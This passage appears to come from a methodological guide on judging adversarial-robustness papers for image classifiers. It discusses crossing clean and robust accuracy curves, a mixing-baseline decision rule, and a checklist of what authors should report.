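When two curves cross, each method is better at some settings, so the methods can't be ranked overall unless someone decides how much each score matters. In Raghunathan and colleagues' table, a user who needs 93% clean accuracy should choose architecture search, and one who needs 55% robust accuracy should choose robust self-training.

Curves can also cross as the attack grows. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) compares a new method with ordinary adversarial training on MNIST, where all the networks have more than 99.4% clean accuracy. When attacks are limited by the total change to an image, measured relative to the image, the new method is more robust against the smallest attacks. Adversarial training with 40 attack steps overtakes it at a limit between 0.012 and 0.014, and leads by 15.7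 points at 0.150. When attacks are limited by the change to each pixel, adversarial training with several attack steps leads at every size tested. Testing only one attack size under one type of limit could therefore have favored either method.

Without an overall ranking, a reviewer can still reach a decision by comparing the new method with everything users could already get from existing models and mixtures of them. The method extends that set if, at even one setting, it is above the mixing baseline by more than tuning and chance could plausibly explain. If it beats the baseline only over a narrow range, the paper should state which users are in that range. A simple way to do this is to report the break-even attack rates at the two ends of the range.

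### What authors should report

- Clean and robust accuracy at several settings, and for an ordinary network of the same design trained on the same images.
- The settings they tried for each method, including the baselines, and how they chose the final version of each network. The test images should play no part in that choice.
- Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at two or more attack sizes, and under an attack designed for the new defence.
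- The size of each network and the number and source of its training images.
- The average and spread of both accuracies over at least three runs, including any runs that failed.
- The mixing baseline between the strongest existing models on either side of the new one.
- The reference point, and the rule that produced it, if they summarise a curve by its area.
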